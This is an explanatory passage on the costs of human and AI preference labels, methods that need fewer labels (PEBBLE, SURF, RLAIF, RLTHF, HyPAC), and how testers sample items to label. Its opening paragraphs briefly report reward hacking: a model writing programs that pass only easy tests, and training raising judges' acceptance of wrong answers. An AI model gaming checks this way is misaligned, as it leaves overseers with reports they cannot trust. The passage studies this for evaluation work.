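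The strongest check doesn't depend on anyone's impression. A biopsy can settle a diagnosis, and a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof, even when the argument is unfamiliar. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they intended. An incomplete check can also fail in the same way as a human judge. In Wen and colleagues' study, a model learned to write programs that passed two easy tests, while a full set averaged 34 tests.

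Many requests have no known answer to check against. Only 19.3 per cent of the prompts in *Search Arena* were simple factual questions. For the rest, a tester can use similar questions with known answers to measure how often judges accept wrong answers, and repeat the measurement for each new version of the system. Suppose half of a system's answers are correct and judges accept 80 per cent of those. If training raises their acceptance of wrong answers from 30 to 48 per cent, overall approval rises from 55 to 64 per cent, even though still only half of the answers are correct.

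## What human labels cost and how to need fewer

Human labels were cheap in 2017. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari comparisons took roughly five hours of labour, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing cost about $25 for a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor.

At those prices, they saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels further. Halving the number of labels would have saved $18 of the $61 total, and an agent that needed no labels would still have cost $25 to train. The labelling estimate covers only the hours spent answering, at the minimum wage, and leaves out finding contractors and writing instructions.

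### Prices in 2026

The 2017 figures come to 0.7 cents per comparison. Labellers now mostly compare texts, which takes much longer than watching two short clips. An average example in HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human comparisons between chatbot answers, has 1,052 tokens (words or pieces of words) and takes about three minutes to read. Also, as models improved, more of their mistakes were ones that only specialists could spot, and specialists charge more.

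*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with prices for 2026, puts the price of one human preference at $1 or more, sometimes over $10 per prompt, and the price of a preference from an AI model at less than a cent. Three studies give more detailed figures. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers and GPT-5.2 looked for hate speech in TikTok comments. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) and *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of comparing texts.

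| Task | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a short comment, 2026 | $0.08 | $0.001 |
| Comparing two summaries, 2023 | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| Comparing two summaries, 2026 | $1.30 | $0.02 |
| Comparing two chatbot answers, 2026 | $1.30 | $0.01 |

The $0.67 is a cloud company's list price per word, multiplied by the length of the texts. The $1.30 is the crowdworker bill of a 2022 project divided by its number of examples. Its workers had to provoke a chatbot into giving bad answers, which is more work than comparing two finished answers. The 2026 AI prices include writing the texts as well as judging them.

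Hourly rates for experts vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's count of advertisements, found rates from $24 to $300 for work in law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026, depending on the platform. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports offers of $400 an hour to attorneys. Advertised rates don't show what people earn. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a copywriter who answered an advertisement for work starting at $45 an hour. Each task took hours because she had to write an ideal answer and a detailed list of criteria, and the project stopped two days after she started.

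*How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites a TIME magazine figure that each major AI lab spends about $1 billion a year on human data. The figure is second-hand, and Lu was writing for the blog of a recruitment company, which benefits from such demand. The evidence about Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data and evaluate models, is firmer. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises a report by The Information on one of Mercor's financial documents. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from developers of foundation models, and it pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. These developers therefore spent roughly $560 million with one supplier in six months, which makes $1 billion a year for a large lab believable.

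For small models, human labels can now cost more than computing. All the experiments by Banerjee and colleagues took about 9,650 GPU hours. At an assumed $1 an hour, that comes to about $9,650, less than the $13,000 they estimate for one set of 10,000 human comparisons. For the largest models, computing probably still costs more than labels.

### A budget for one test

Detecting a 55 per cent preference for a new version takes about 780 comparisons. The table shows the wages at different rates:

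| Hourly rate | 4 seconds each (52 minutes) | 5 minutes each (65 hours) | 5 minutes each, three judges per pair (195 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.25, US minimum wage | $6 | $471 | $1,414 |
| $12, crowdworkers | $10 | $780 | $2,340 |
| $45, copywriter | $39 | $2,925 | $8,775 |
| $300, expert on the best-paying platform | $260 | $19,500 | $58,500 |
| $400, attorney | $347 | $26,000 | $78,000 |

Suppliers also charge fees on top of wages. The crowdworking platform in the TikTok study added a third. If a supplier pays two-thirds of its revenue to workers, as Mercor does, the customer pays one and a half times the wages, so the test with $26,000 in wages costs $39,000.

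Using three judges per pair is often a poor use of money. Suppose each answer has a 20 per cent chance of being flipped at random. The majority of three answers is then wrong 10.4 per cent of the time, and the test needs about 1,240 pairs, or 3,700 answers. With one judge per pair, it needs 2,180 answers. The 195 hours in the table yield 2,340 answers, which is enough if each answer is for a different pair, but not if three judges each label the same 780 pairs. Several judges per pair make sense when new outputs are expensive, as with real robots, or when the tester wants to know how much people disagree.

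### Exploring before asking

An untrained policy moves almost at random, so its clips give people little to choose between. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, let the agent explore before anyone gives a label. During this phase, the reward for reaching a situation is:

exploration reward = ln(distance to the k-th nearest situation in memory)

The number k is fixed. An agent that doesn't move soon gets very little reward, because its memory fills with almost identical situations. By the time labelling starts, the agent's clips show more varied and coherent movement.

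The method also gets more out of each label by reusing old experience and recalculating its rewards whenever the reward model changes. On a four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards improved performance considerably, and exploring first improved it further.

With 1,400 answers from a simulated labeller, the agents matched agents trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. An updated version of the 2017 method got up to 2,100 answers and still did worse than the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also taught Hopper to backflip from 50 human comparisons, while the 2017 work used 900. In both cases the researchers gave the answers themselves and reported no success rate, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.

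Needing 850 fewer comparisons saves about $6 at 2017 prices. It would save about $28,000 if each comparison took an attorney five minutes at $400 an hour.

People still give all the labels, so each label is as reliable as before, but a mistake matters more when there are fewer labels. One wrong answer is 2 per cent of 50 answers but only about 0.1 per cent of 900. PEBBLE often did poorly in the *B-Pref* tests when labellers made mistakes.

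### Letting a program label the rest

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added two kinds of label to PEBBLE that need no extra human judgement. The reward model labels pairs that nobody has judged, and training uses these labels only if the model gives one clip a probability above 99 per cent of being preferred (99.9 per cent in some tasks). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 99 per cent corresponds to a score difference of 4.6. SURF also takes a shorter stretch from each clip in a judged pair and keeps the person's answer for the shortened pair.

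A robot arm needed only 400 answers from a simulated labeller to learn to open a window as well as it did with the true reward, whereas PEBBLE had needed 2,500. In a walking task, the benefit was greatest with only 50 or 100 answers.

Both kinds of free label can be wrong. If a person chose a clip for its clean landing and the program cuts the landing off, their answer may not fit the shortened clip. A reward model can also give a wrong label with high confidence, and it then trains on that mistake. Luu and colleagues saw signs of this when they tested *SURF* on recorded behaviour with ten labelled pairs. Their method, which uses a video network to copy labels to similar pairs, doesn't rely on the reward model's confidence.

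| Recordings | Ten labels only | With *SURF* | With labels copied by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, early training | 36.5 | 9.3 | 91.1 |
| Hopper, half expert | 89.1 | 65.5 | 105.7 |
| Four robot-arm tasks, average success (%) | 31.0 | 51.0 | 67.6 |

Without copied labels, matching the true reward took roughly 50 to 100 labels for the walking robots and about 1,000 for the arm tasks. With copying, a real robot arm lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts using five human labels, and opened a drawer in seven of ten using ten labels. With the same human labels but no copying, it succeeded in five of ten attempts at each task, though ten attempts are too few to rule out luck as the reason for the difference.

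Any bias in the video network can carry over to the reward. Training only on recordings also risks the reward exploitation seen in Pong, because nobody compares the new policy's own behaviour.

### AI labels for training

A language model can also give the comparisons, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a term from Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI. For robots, a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, can score a video against a written description of the task. Luu and colleagues describe these scores as often noisy and inconsistent. Asking the models for feedback instead depends on carefully written prompts.

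Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI-made data at equal cost. They trained three language models of seven to eight billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred answers and then to favour them over the rejected ones. $1,000 bought either 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 AI-made ones. At every budget up to that amount, the AI data did at least as well as each of three human datasets on helpfulness. Human data did better only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summaries, human data did worse at every budget tested. One model reached a win rate of 59 per cent with $13,000 of human data and 72 per cent with AI data costing $1,000 or less.

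Most of the improvement from the AI data, though, came from the first few hundred dollars' worth. With $1,000 of AI data, one model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88 to 79 per cent, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent.

These results probably overstate the quality of AI labels. A language model judged the trained models, and it may share preferences with the language model that supplied the labels. In a check on 50 helpfulness comparisons, the judge agreed with two of the researchers 72 and 76 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time. The datasets also contained different answers. The AI-made data had new answers from a chatbot, while the human summary data dated from 2020 and one of the helpfulness datasets consisted of Reddit comments. A model that learns to imitate old or unsuitable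 answers will do badly however carefully people compared them. A fair test of the labels themselves would need people and AI to judge the same pairs of answers.

The Reddit dataset also shows that human labels can be easy to collect but harmful to train on. Its preferences come from votes that users had already cast, and training on them made all three models worse.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes human data as having high noise and low bias. AI labels tend to have low noise and high bias. When Banerjee and colleagues had their labelling model judge each helpfulness pair 32 times, 92 per cent of its votes matched its majority choice, but more votes don't correct a bias that affects every pair.

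A small set of human labels can correct part of this bias. Simply mixing the two kinds of data didn't help in either study that tried it. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a policy trained on both beat one trained on human labels alone only 48 per cent of the time. Frankel and colleagues instead use the human labels to estimate how far the AI labels push training in the wrong direction. With plenty of AI labels, the best weight for this correction is:

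a = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the size of the AI labels' bias, n is the number of human labels, and S/n is the noise from having so few of them. If B² equals S/n, the weight is 0.5 and half the bias remains. With four times as many human labels, the weight rises to 0.8 and a fifth of the bias remains. Accepting some bias to reduce noise can be sensible in training, but in a test it would pull the reported result towards the AI judge's labels.

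### Sending only the hard items to people

If a model labels most items well, people need to label only the ones it is likely to get wrong. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels all the data, a reward model learns from these labels, and the pattern of the reward model's scores shows which items were hard to label. People then label those items. The method matched the accuracy of fully human labelling with 6 to 7 per cent of the human labels.

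*ACT as Human* (2025) calculates the cost of labelling 50,000 images. Human labels at eight cents each would cost $4,000. Having a model label all the images and then criticise its own labels costs $200, and having people correct the 10 per cent it flags costs another $400, for a total of $600. Using a second model as the critic raised the total to $2,500.

However, nobody checks the images that the model doesn't flag. Suppose the model mislabels 3,000 images and flags 2,400 of those. The 600 errors it was confident about stay in the data. Those images at least have a correct label. Comparing two poems depends on taste, so even a confident model may choose differently from the people whose labels it replaces.

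*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) limits such errors. The method sends easy items to a fast model, harder ones to a slower reasoning model and the hardest to people. It sets the two thresholds so that the overall error rate very probably stays below a chosen level, and it cut labelling costs by 78.5 per cent. But the guarantee covers only the average, so with a limit of 5 per cent, the method could still get half the items wrong in a category that makes up a tenth of the data.

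### Choosing test items to label

Some test items don't need a human label. If two versions of a system give exactly the same answer to a prompt, a program can record a tie.

For the others, a tester can label more of the outputs on which an automatic judge is unsure. This is a form of *stratified sampling*, in which the tester divides the items into groups and draws a random sample from each. Take the earlier example of a judge that passed 60 per cent of 10,000 outputs when people would have passed 55, and suppose its confidence predicts its mistakes:

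| | Judge confident | Judge unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs | 70% | 30% |
| Disagreement with people | 6% | 36% |
| Average correction | −2 points | −12 points |
| Labels in a random sample of 500 | 350 | 150 |
| Labels with the best split | 250 | 250 |

The tester has to weight each group's correction by its share of all outputs:

0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × (−12) = −5 points

The estimate is still 55 per cent, but the margin of error falls from 3.5 points to 3.2. Or the tester can keep the original margin with about 410 human labels instead of 500. Collecting 90 fewer labels saves $3,000, at five minutes per label and $400 an hour.

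Without the weights, the average correction over the 500 labels would be −7 points, and the tester would report 53 per cent. The saving also depends on how well the judge's confidence predicts its mistakes. If mistakes are equally common in both groups, splitting the labels evenly between them gives a wider margin of error than a random sample.

Unlike someone preparing training data, a tester can't leave the confident group to the judge. Labelling only the outputs the judge is unsure about would give a correction of −3.6 points and a pass rate of 56.4 per cent. The tester couldn't find the missing 1.4 points without human labels in the confident group.
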